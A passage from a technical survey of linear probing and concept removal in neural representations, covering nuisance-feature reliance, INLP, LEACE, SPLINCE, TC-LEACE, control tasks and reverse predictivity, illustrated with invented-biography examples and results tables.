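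The classifier relies on the large correlated coordinate for most examples and memorises the exceptions by their noise. Adding an exception's noise vector, multiplied by its label, to the weights shifts that example's output toward its label by an amount that grows with the number of coordinates d. The effect on any other example is random and grows only as √d, so with enough noise coordinates the classifier can correct the exceptions with little effect on the rest. Puli and colleagues prove that if there are few enough exceptions and the correlated coordinate is large enough, the max-margin classifier depends more on that coordinate than on the perfect coordinate. Text encoders typically have hundreds of coordinates or more, so a probe on a real encoder is probably closer to this case than to the four-corner case.

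They propose training methods that favour equal outputs over a large minimum output. In their setting, if there are more examples than coordinates, a linear classifier with the same correct-side output for every training example must use only the perfect coordinate. This result depends on the concept feature having the same size in every example. In the four-point example, where z_p can be 1 or 3, the max-margin probe gives equal outputs and the clean probe does not, so these methods would favour the wrong probe.

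### Deleting the directions that probes find

A nuisance weight does more harm when a researcher uses the probe to edit the representation. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which removes a concept by deleting one probe direction after another:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept, and scale its weights to a unit vector ŵ.
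2. Replace every vector z with z − (ŵ·z)ŵ. This removes the component along ŵ, so the probe's weights now give zero on every example.
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label.

The researcher then retrains the main-task classifier's final layer on what is left. Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, using 300 probes to remove gender from BERT's vectors. The classifier then recognised women's and men's true professions at more similar rates, with a measure of the gap falling from 0.184 to 0.095. Accuracy on profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. These figures alone don't separate the accuracy lost by removing gender from the accuracy lost by deleting profession features along with it.

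Theorem 3.2 of Kumar and colleagues describes how such damage arises. If the first probe gives weight to both blocks, projecting out its direction mixes them. In the four-point example, ŵ is (0.71, 0.71), and the projection turns (z_p, z_m) into

((z_p − z_m)/2, (z_m − z_p)/2).

Suppose a main-task classifier predicts only from the sign of the nuisance coordinate. Before the projection, its output for the point (2, 1) is 1. After the projection, if its weights are unchanged, the output is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, so the predicted class changes. The point (−2, 1) has the same nuisance value, but its output becomes 1.5, so the projection has made the classifier depend on the concept.

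The first projection sends (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the origin, (3, −1) to (2, −2) and (−3, 1) to (−2, 2). A probe can still classify three of the four points correctly, so INLP takes a second step, which deletes the only remaining direction and reduces every vector to zero. If the first step had deleted the true concept direction (1, 0), INLP would have stopped there with z_m intact, because z_m alone predicts the concept no better than chance.

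The theorem also covers a first probe that uses only the nuisance block. The projection then damages the nuisance features and leaves the concept features unchanged. Kumar and colleagues call this case very unlikely, but their assumptions rule it out for a max-margin probe, because the concept block separates every training example and tilting a nuisance-only probe towards it would increase the margin.

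A projection is not invertible, so later steps provably cannot restore the information it removes. They can remove the concept information that has leaked into the nuisance coordinates, but only by deleting the nuisance information mixed with it. The effect on the main task may be mild in a larger representation, because each probe for a binary concept removes only one direction, and a retrained final layer can use the main-task information that remains in the others.

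INLP can also delete nuisance information when its first probe uses only the target concept. In the 1,000 invented biographies, deleting the gender coordinate leaves profession, which still predicts gender with 80% accuracy. Under its stopping rule, INLP therefore takes another step, which deletes profession.

For the real biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession, which helps with this problem. In the invented biographies, a probe trained only on nurses has to use z_p, so INLP stops once it has deleted z_p. Training within one profession doesn't protect against nuisance features that vary within that profession, such as writing style, if they happen to correlate with gender.

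## Finding and limiting nuisance use on real data

Lemma 3.1 covers max-margin probes on disentangled representations, so it can't establish what an ordinary probe does on a trained text encoder. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues tested this on four datasets without requiring the encoders to satisfy the lemma's assumptions. So that they would know the correct result in advance, they trained classifiers for which using the concept wouldn't help with the main task, then tried to remove the concept from them.

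### Removing a concept the classifier does not use

| Dataset | Main task | Concept | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Presence of a negation word | RoBERTa |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | RoBERTa |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race | RoBERTa |
| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | Sum of GloVe vectors |

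The experiments used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, trained further on each of the three real datasets. Each main-task classifier was trained only on examples with the same concept value, such as tweets from users of one gender, so the concept label could not help it predict anything. INLP was then used to remove the concept, with the predictive correlation κ varied in the data given to INLP and the classifier's own weights kept fixed. Correct removal should leave the accuracy of such a classifier unchanged.

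Instead, accuracy on Synthetic-Text eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, at every value of κ, and it fell sooner when κ was higher. At every κ except 0.5, accuracy also fell to the level of guessing on MultiNLI and below 60% on the two Twitter datasets. This pattern fits the previous section's explanation that probes rely more on main-task features when the correlation is stronger, and that deleting the probes' directions deletes those features too.

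One possible precaution is to stop INLP as soon as main-task accuracy starts to drop. On Synthetic-Text with κ = 0.8, accuracy started to drop at around the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP started, so stopping there would have left the classifier more reliant on length.

These results undermine amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues remove a property with INLP and treat a drop in the model's performance as evidence that the model used the property. The drop may instead come from main-task features that INLP removed along with the property.

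Deleting the same number of random directions would be too weak a control, because they rarely line up with the main-task features, while the directions of a correlated probe do. A better control would be to repeat the removal on a classifier trained only on examples with a single concept value. If that classifier loses as much accuracy, the drop is not evidence that the original classifier uses the concept. Kumar and colleagues do not measure how large this error was in the original study of BERT's word predictions, so that study's conclusions are uncertain rather than refuted.

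Adversarial removal fails for a related reason. It trains a probe together with the main classifier and adjusts the representation so that the classifier does well and the probe does badly. Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues assumes a fixed disentangled representation followed by a trainable linear layer. It shows that, under conditions like those of Lemma 3.1, some layer that keeps concept features gives the probe the same accuracy as a layer that removes them, and gives the main classifier a larger margin. Low probe accuracy therefore can't guide training towards the correct layer. In their experiments, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation in MultiNLI without eliminating it, made no significant difference on the Twitter datasets, and introduced reliance on length in Synthetic-Text, where ordinary training had produced none.

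### The spuriousness score

Kumar and colleagues could measure reliance on length directly because they could edit the sentences. For concepts that are hard to edit, they propose a score based on the examples that go against the correlation. If S_min is the set of these examples, f is the classifier under test, and f* is a reference classifier that does not use the unwanted features, the spuriousness score is

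ψ(f) = |1 − Acc(f, S_min) / Acc(f*, S_min)|,

where Acc is accuracy on S_min. The score applies to a main-task classifier or, with the roles of the two labels swapped, to a probe.

In the 1,000 invented biographies, S_min contains the 100 male nurses and the 100 female surgeons. Suppose a gender probe trained on everyone classifies 126 of these 200 people correctly (63%), and a reference probe trained only on nurses classifies 180 correctly (90%). The spuriousness score is then |1 − 0.63/0.90| = 0.3. If the first probe is right on 98% of the other 800 people, its overall accuracy is 91%, which would not reveal the problem. A probe that relied entirely on profession would misclassify everyone in S_min and have a spuriousness score of 1.

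The score requires both labels for every example and a clean reference. A reference trained only on nurses may still use features such as writing style. Its accuracy on S_min may then be too low, which would make the other probe look cleaner than it is. The score also doesn't separate nuisance use from general inaccuracy. Guessing at random gives 50% on S_min and a score of 0.44 against the same reference, so researchers should report accuracy on the majority groups alongside the score. On Synthetic-Text, the score and the direct measure from edited sentences had a correlation of 0.83.

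### Image probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested whether an image probe needs examples of its concept. They studied concept activation vectors, which are usually the weights of a linear probe scaled to length 1. The encoder was ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and the concepts were 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars. Each probe learned from 50 images with the object and 50 without it.

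They built a deliberately misaligned probe for each concept:

1. Train a standard probe, for example for horses.
2. Run it on images without horses until it has wrongly classified 50 of them as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test the second probe on real images with and without horses.

The second probe's training data contains no horses, yet probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard ones and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was 0.62. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that tend to occur in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

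The accuracy result is strong evidence that a probe can score well without learning its concept. The similarity between the probes is harder to interpret. The second was trained on images selected using the first, so some resemblance is inevitable. The probes may also share features that aren't nuisance features. If many of the false positives are cows, the second probe may detect four legs and a long muzzle. Adding a horse to an image changes these features, so they are concept-causal under Definition 2.1, even though they don't distinguish horses from cows.

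Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random images that did not contain the object. They call accuracy on these images "hard accuracy". They also tested probes trained with outlines of the objects, a method that rewards the probe for finding evidence where the object is. A further variant uses the same weights at every position in the image.

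| Probe | Original images | Replaced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference between class means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Trained on object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Average of standard and outline weights | 83.1% | 57.1% |
| Standard, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% |

The standard probe lost almost all of its advantage over guessing. Part of this loss may come from the encoder, because ResNet50 may represent an object poorly when it appears on an unrelated background. The best result, 60.7%, could likewise mean either that none of the probes found the right direction or that the encoder has no direction that responds to the object and ignores the background. Hard accuracy can reveal a problem with the probe's output, but it doesn't show whether the encoder is disentangled.

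Maps of the image positions that contribute to a probe's output revealed less obvious confounds. Probes for "building" often relied on an upper corner of the image, possibly because sky there indicates that a photograph was taken outdoors. This reliance was much less common when probes used the same weights at every position.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend judging probes by such maps, by hard accuracy, by the share of positive evidence that falls inside the object's outline, and by robustness to changes that do not affect the concept. Their robustness score compares the change in the probe's output with the total change in the vector. The score needs a baseline because a random direction would also score close to 1, since most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given change. The standard probe, for example, scored 0.94 for robustness when the background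 was replaced, although its hard accuracy was only 55.1%.

They recommend using the difference between class means as the probe for small datasets, classifiers for large ones, and probes trained on object outlines where these are available. They also warn against choosing a layer by accuracy alone, because the layer with the most accurate probe may not have the best-aligned one. For language models, they suggest training probes to give the same output when the spelling, capitalisation or language of a text changes, but they did not test this.

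### Changing the data a probe learns from

The simplest remedy for a known correlation is to balance the four combinations of labels. In the invented biographies, a researcher could bring κ to 0.5 by discarding 300 female nurses and 300 male surgeons, which leaves 100 people in each group, or by keeping everyone and giving male nurses and female surgeons four times as much weight.

Kumar and colleagues' experiments suggest that balancing helps but is not enough. On their three real datasets, the balanced setting (κ = 0.5) was the only one in which INLP did not ruin the main-task classifier. On Synthetic-Text, main-task accuracy still fell to 50% at κ = 0.5, and the probes' spuriousness scores came close to 1 in the early steps at every κ. Balancing the labels does not balance every nuisance feature or guarantee that the nuisance features are uninformative at the margin points.

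Weighting examples doesn't move the boundary of a max-margin probe, because the probe has to satisfy y(w·z + b) ≥ 1 for every example, whatever its weight. Discarding examples does move the boundary if some of them are margin points. Weights do affect a probe trained with a fixed penalty or for a limited number of steps, as most probes are in practice.

Both forms of balancing require labels for the nuisance as well as the concept. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods fail or become much weaker when these labels are unavailable or when some combinations of concept and nuisance are missing from the training data. For example, reweighting cannot balance gender among nurses if the dataset has no male nurses.

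A researcher can instead hold the main-task label fixed by training the gender probe only on nurses, which is how Kumar and colleagues define their clean reference probe. Any feature that has the same value for all nurses then can't help predict gender. Before training, the researcher should subtract the nurses' average from every feature. Otherwise, a feature that always equals 1 for nurses can act as part of the probe's constant term, and the probe's output will shift when the feature becomes −1 for surgeons. The main drawback is the loss of data. In the invented biographies, half the examples are lost, and only 100 of the remaining 500 are men.

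Counterexamples can help a probe that is free to change its weights. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that both the accuracy and the hard accuracy of standard probes improved as the training set grew from 10 to 250 images per class. Differences between class means did not improve in this way. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, one horse on a beach hardly changes the average, but a classifier may have to reduce its weight on grass to classify that horse correctly. It may also memorise the exception, as in the simulation by Puli and colleagues. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose collecting difficult images without the concept, but they did not test whether this reduces nuisance use.

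Counterfactual pairs target nuisance use more directly. Suppose z and z′ represent two texts that differ only in a nuisance property, such as a nurse's biography and the same biography rewritten for a surgeon. A clean probe gives both the same output, so w·(z − z′) = 0. A researcher can add the penalty

λ Σᵢ (w·(zᵢ − zᵢ′))²

to the training loss, where i runs over the pairs and λ sets the penalty's strength.

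The penalty constrains only the nuisance directions that the pairs cover. Covering a 50-dimensional nuisance subspace takes at least 50 pairs with linearly independent differences. Kumar and colleagues recommend, but did not test, a related approach for main-task classifiers that uses pairs differing only in the concept. They caution that its quality depends on how diverse the pairs are and whether they capture every aspect of the concept.

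### Refitting the last layer

The same remedies apply to a main-task classifier. A researcher can freeze the encoder and replace the final layer with one fitted on balanced data. This can work only if the encoder has kept the main-task features. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Kirichenko and colleagues, among others, as evidence that networks trained on correlated data tend to learn both the main-task features and the spurious ones.

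If a refitted layer or a rebalanced probe does well in all four groups, the encoder must contain enough linear information to predict the label even where the usual correlation fails. In that case, the earlier errors came from the original final layer or probe.

Success in all four groups does not show that the encoder is disentangled. Suppose an encoder outputs the single number g + 0.5p, where g is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and p is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon. The four groups have the values 1.5 (female nurses), 0.5 (female surgeons), −0.5 (male nurses) and −1.5 (male surgeons). The sign always matches gender, so a probe can score 100% on balanced data. But any linear probe that responds to this number also responds to profession, so no clean linear probe exists. To detect this, a researcher has to check whether the probe's output changes with profession, as well as whether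 its predictions are correct.

### Removing the concept while keeping the main task

Several newer methods try to remove a concept without the damage INLP causes. They differ in which directions they treat as belonging to the concept. *LEACE* (2023) fits the removal in one step instead of training one probe after another. It makes the average vector the same for every value of the concept, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess on the data used for fitting. Among all linear maps with an added constant that achieve this, it changes the vectors least in average squared distance.

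LEACE does not assume that z has a concept block and a nuisance block. For a binary concept, it deletes the direction of the difference between the class means, whatever features contribute to it. In the invented biographies with the ideal encoder (z_p, z_m), this direction is (1, 0.6), because profession has a correlation of 0.6 with gender. LEACE turns each vector into

(0, z_m − 0.6z_p).

A linear probe can no longer predict gender from this vector across the whole population. But the second coordinate, which originally encoded only profession, now also depends on gender. It is 0.4 for female nurses and 1.6 for male nurses, so anyone who knows a person is a nurse can tell the person's gender from it.

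Holstege and colleagues' joint subspace estimation makes a stronger assumption, that the concept and the main task occupy orthogonal subspaces. This is the second version of the assumption in this report. The method fits two logistic regressions together, one for each label, and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. It repeatedly projects out main-task directions before choosing a concept direction, and uses statistical tests to decide when to stop. If it finds the right directions in the invented biographies, it deletes z_p and leaves z_m intact. Profession still predicts gender with 80% accuracy, so the method lacks LEACE's guarantee.

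Holstege and colleagues report that joint subspace estimation outperformed existing removal methods on two image datasets and on MultiNLI. They acknowledge that real encoders may not have the structure the method assumes. In the earlier example z′ = (z_p + 2z_m, z_m), the clean probes for gender and profession have weights (1, −2) and (0, 1), which are not perpendicular, so the method cannot find both. Holstege and colleagues argue that large subspaces may still contain perpendicular parts that predict the two labels well.

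SPLINCE, first published under the name SPLICE, keeps LEACE's guarantee and adds a condition to protect the main task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, write the two conditions as

PΣ_zp = 0 and PΣ_zm = Σ_zm,

where P is the projection, Σ_zp is the covariance of z with the concept label, and Σ_zm is its covariance with the main-task label. The first condition removes the concept and the second leaves the main-task covariance unchanged. Both can hold only if the two covariances do not point along the same line. The method also relies on the conjecture that main-task information lies in the directions that covary with the main-task label.

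In the invented biographies, the protected direction is (0.6, 1), which contains some gender as well as profession. SPLINCE replaces each vector with this direction multiplied by (z_m − 0.6z_p)/0.64. The multiplier is a scaled-up version of the coordinate that LEACE kept, so the two methods retain the same information. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that projections that delete the same directions give identical predictions after a researcher refits a linear classifier without a penalty, provided the best fit is unique. SPLINCE's predictions can differ from LEACE's only when the researcher uses a penalty or keeps the old classifier.

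They tested the penalised case on the biographies of De-Arteaga and colleagues, with a BERT model trained to recognise professors. As the correlation between gender and profession in the training data grew, SPLINCE kept more accuracy than LEACE on test data without the correlation, both overall and in the least accurate of the four groups.

Holstege and colleagues also applied LEACE and SPLINCE to the last layer of Llama language models, without refitting, to stop the models from choosing "he" or "she" by stereotype, as with "plumber", while keeping factual gender, as with "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7. The multiplier was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.0 to 7.7 after LEACE and to 13.4 after SPLINCE. Both methods reduced the stereotype multiplier from 3.6–4.0 to 0.8–0.9,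 where 1 means no effect. SPLINCE left factual gender with a stronger effect than LEACE did in both models. But preserving a covariance did not preserve the models' behaviour, since the factual multiplier rose substantially in Llama 2 7B and fell substantially in Llama 3 8B. Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory of when SPLINCE should beat LEACE, and that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

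### Why removal from the whole population leaves a trace

The gender information that LEACE and SPLINCE leave among nurses is unavoidable. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the concept and the main-task label are associated, no method can linearly remove the concept both in the whole population and within each main-task class while keeping a linear signal for the main task.

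The invented biographies show why. Suppose a linear score averages a for nurses and b for surgeons, regardless of gender. Since 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, the score averages 0.8a + 0.2b for women and 0.2a + 0.8b for men, a difference of 0.6(a − b). Removing gender from the whole population requires this difference to be zero, so a must equal b, and the score then no longer distinguishes nurses from surgeons.

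He and colleagues therefore propose TC-LEACE, which removes the differences between concept values within each main-task class. In the invented biographies, women and men in the same profession differ only along (1, 0), so the method deletes that direction and turns each vector into (0.6z_m, z_m). All nurses then have the same vector, so gender can be predicted from it only through profession. The method treats any difference between women and men in the same profession as part of the concept, so it would also delete writing style if style correlated with gender among nurses.

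They tested this on chest X-rays. The main task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Measure (AUROC) | Original vectors | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
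|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier for a collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Best attempt to detect a tube, diagnosis held fixed | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Linear attempt to detect a tube, diagnosis held fixed | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE preserved much more of the main task than LEACE did and left about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis. A test on the whole population would have missed that information. The best tube detector that wasn't given the diagnosis scored 0.804 after LEACE, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the vectors appeared to add no information beyond the diagnosis.

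The benefit of TC-LEACE depends on a strong association between the attributes. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly associated, the improvement in the main task did not pass the significance test that He and colleagues had fixed in advance. But in the most strongly associated third of the pairs, TC-LEACE avoided about two-thirds of the loss that LEACE caused in comparisons between people with different concept values. Neither method protects against nonlinear probes, which explains why the best attempts in the table did so much better than the linear ones. TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of every label combination. The X-ray data had only about 100 images with a tube and no collapsed lung, and TC-LEACE had to use them to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions.

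## What probe accuracy shows about the representation

Refitting a probe or deleting its directions changes the probe's output, but neither explains why the probe was accurate. A probe can learn much from its labelled examples even if the encoder does not keep the concept separate from everything else. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising.

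### Control tasks

The main example in "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". The control task assigns each distinct word a random tag and uses it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might count as an adverb throughout. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

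ELMo is a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point gain on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo stores more about parts of speech than a linear probe can read.

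Selectivity also changed how the layers compared. The figures below are for linear probes.

| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's context-free word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is hardly more accurate than one on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the untrained network's probe relies on word identity, which predicts the tag fairly well because most words usually have the same tag, and that the second layer's probe has to use something else. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The control probe and the real probe are separate classifiers, so a feature that the control probe can read may not be one that the real probe uses.

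*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. The control task's random tags are assigned by word, so a representation that encodes word identity already contains the information the task needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) has the same aim as the control task but replaces it with a measure of how few bits are needed to transmit the labels using the probe, which penalizes the probe's complexity.

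Neither accuracy nor selectivity shows whether a probe relies on a feature that is merely correlated with the concept. Suppose an encoder is given 1,000 invented biographies of people in two professions and keeps only the profession, which predicts gender well enough for a gender probe to score 80%. On a control task that gives each biography a random binary label, a probe scores about 50%, because its inputs are only two distinct vectors, one for each profession. The selectivity is the difference, a respectable 30 points, even though the representation contains no gender features.

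A control task can test whether a probe relies on a confound the researcher has identified. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning succeed when copied into another run of the model. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One of the controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between state and label. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

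The equivalent control for the biographies shuffles the gender labels among nurses and, separately, among surgeons. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still reach about 80% accuracy by using profession. With the profession-only encoder, a probe therefore does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, while with an ideal encoder it reaches 100%, an advantage of 20 points. Such an advantage means that the probe uses something besides profession. The probe may still use profession as well, and the control does not rule out the use of other nuisances that were not held fixed.

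### Linear readout from random features

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, raise a concern about the encoder rather than the probe. They argue that a linear probe can read almost any reasonably smooth property of the input from a wide enough encoder, even if the encoder's weights are random.

Suppose each coordinate of z is a randomly drawn function ψ of the input x, such as the cosine of a random weighted sum of pixels. Many properties s(x) are averages of such functions with suitable weights β:

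s(x) = E[β(ω)ψ_ω(x)],

where ω stands for the random draw. A probe that gives coordinate i the weight β(ω_i)/d, where d is the number of coordinates, computes a sample average in place of the true one. Its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K bounds the size of the random functions and R measures how complicated s is when built out of them. The error goes to zero as d grows, although nobody has trained the encoder on anything.

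The result guarantees that good weights exist, but a probe may not find them from a limited number of examples. A complicated property may also need far more coordinates than real encoders have. Whether random features matter in practice therefore has to be tested, and the results vary. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that builds molecules, along with an untrained copy of it. Across 32,054 molecules, the untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained network on every property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports that random weights matched or beat pretrained ones for three of six brain-wave encoders on sleep staging, but for only one of six on detecting the brain's response to an event. Two random copies of the same encoder differed by 0.030 on average, so a single copy is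 an unreliable baseline.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing this comparison formally, with the randomised network as the null hypothesis. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. When applied to probes, the test eliminated some apparent discoveries and substantially shrank others.

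If a probe is equally accurate on a trained network and a random one, training did not make the concept readable. Equal accuracy is not evidence that the representation is entangled, though. If the input already keeps two properties in complementary subspaces, a random invertible linear layer keeps them in complementary subspaces too, so a probe can read one property without the other before the network is trained.

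### Three checks on the representation

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore ask how much of the representation z a set of factors accounts for. In a linear world model, their term for one extreme, z is almost entirely a linear function of the factors. At the other extreme, the factors can be read from z but account for little of its variation. They propose three checks to place an encoder between these extremes.

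**Reverse predictivity** swaps the probe's input and output. Let s be the vector of factors, ẑ(s) the best linear prediction of z from s, and z̄ the average of z. Then

R²_rev = 1 − E‖z − ẑ(s)‖² / E‖z − z̄‖².

This is the share of z's total variance that the factors explain linearly, while the usual forward R² is the share of the factors' variance that z explains. The idea comes from *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), which compared artificial networks with monkey brains. Models predicted neurons better than neurons predicted models, whereas predictions between monkeys worked equally well in both directions.

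A few factors can't explain all of a representation that varies in hundreds of directions, so reverse R² has a ceiling. If λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the variances of z along its principal directions, and r is the number of linearly independent factors, the ceiling is

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

The prediction ẑ(s) varies in at most r dimensions, and no r-dimensional subspace captures more variance than the top r principal directions, so R²_rev is at most C_r. Dividing R²_rev by C_r gives the share of the attainable variance that the factors explain.

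**Spectral concentration** measures how well the factors align with those leading directions. The researcher keeps the top r principal components of z, rescales each to variance 1, and computes reverse R² on them. A score of 1 means that every leading component is a linear function of the factors.

**Transfer** means training a probe under one condition and testing it under another, for example on drawings in a different style.

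Kutluozen and colleagues tested the checks on a simulation with two known factors. They drew the factors from a square, passed them through 256 fixed random cosines, and fed the result to a two-layer network whose output is z. They left some networks with random weights and trained others so that a linear layer on z predicted the two factors. The results below are for z with 1,024 coordinates.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration |
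|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 | about 1 |
| Trained, no penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 | about 1 |
| Random | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.71 |

A probe could already read the factors from the random network at a width of about 100. Reverse R² clearly distinguishes this network from the trained ones, but spectral concentration does so less well at this width. The weight penalty matters because reading a factor from a direction in which z barely varies requires large weights. Penalising those weights pushes training to give the factors more of the variance in z, but does not make the probe more accurate.

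### Pretrained image encoders

SVG-World is a set of computer-drawn scenes used to run the same checks on real encoders. Each scene has four people and two animals, and the factors are the 12 numbers that set their positions. The same layouts come in an underwater style (AquaWorld) and a Western style (WestWorld), with 10,000 scenes in each. The main encoder is DINOv3-B/16, which was trained on unlabelled images. Its CLS vector summarises an image in 768 numbers.

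| DINOv3-B/16, CLS features | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty on the probe | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², penalty chosen by cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling, AquaWorld | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The choice of penalty alone doubles the random network's forward R², because the network's features vary much less and a fixed penalty therefore constrains the probe more. That choice barely affects reverse R². Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretraining adds structure aligned with the factors, but that the encoder is still far from a linear world model.

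Their pixel control weakens the first half of that conclusion. On the raw images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, forward R² is 0.995, reverse R² is 0.17, and the factors account for 0.42 of the ceiling. By these measures, DINOv3's summary vector is no more aligned with the positions than the pixels are. The random network may score badly because it scrambles structure in the image, in which case scoring higher than it is only a modest result.

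Decoding can also improve while the share of the representation explained by the concept falls. Of the three DINOv3 models tested, the largest had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.914 versus 0.855) but a lower reverse R² (0.169 versus 0.257).

On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, reverse R² was 0.28 to 0.36 of its ceiling for pretrained encoders and 0.07 to 0.11 for random ones. CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, had a higher reverse R² than DINOv3's CLS vector (0.192 versus 0.170), but both reached 0.28 of their ceilings.

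Results were mixed on three standard disentanglement datasets, which show single objects on plain backgrounds. Each cell lists the pretrained encoder's result first, then the average for five random encoders.

| Dataset | Encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| dSprites | CLIP | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
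| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.91 |
| MPI3D | DINOv3 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| MPI3D | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.09 |

In half the rows, the random encoder has a much larger share than the pretrained one. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that position, size and colour account for much of the variation in such simple pictures, so a random network that stays close to its input scores highly without learning anything. On 3D Shapes, raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84.

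The comparison also depends on how the researcher encodes the factors. On 3D Shapes, DINOv3 scores 0.559 below its random version when the researcher represents each angle as a sine and cosine pair, but 0.075 above it when the researcher uses a single number. This choice changes the sign of two of the six comparisons.

### Variance is not separation

Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration measure how much of z the factors occupy. Disentanglement means that the concept and the nuisance occupy different parts of z, which can be completely unrelated to how much of it the factors occupy.

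Take z = (z_p, z_m) with independent blocks of one coordinate each. The concept coordinate z_p is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1, and z_m has variance 99. This encoder satisfies the strictest version of the assumption, and the clean probe with weights (1, 0) reads the concept perfectly. But the concept predicts only its own coordinate, so

R²_rev = 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01.

Comparing reverse R² with its ceiling does not help. The ceiling for one factor is 99/100, so the concept reaches about 1% of it, and spectral concentration is zero because the leading component is pure nuisance. Spreading the nuisance variance over 99 coordinates with variance 1 each would leave reverse R² at 0.01 but lower the ceiling to 0.01. The concept would then reach 100% of the ceiling, although the blocks are equally separate in both encoders.

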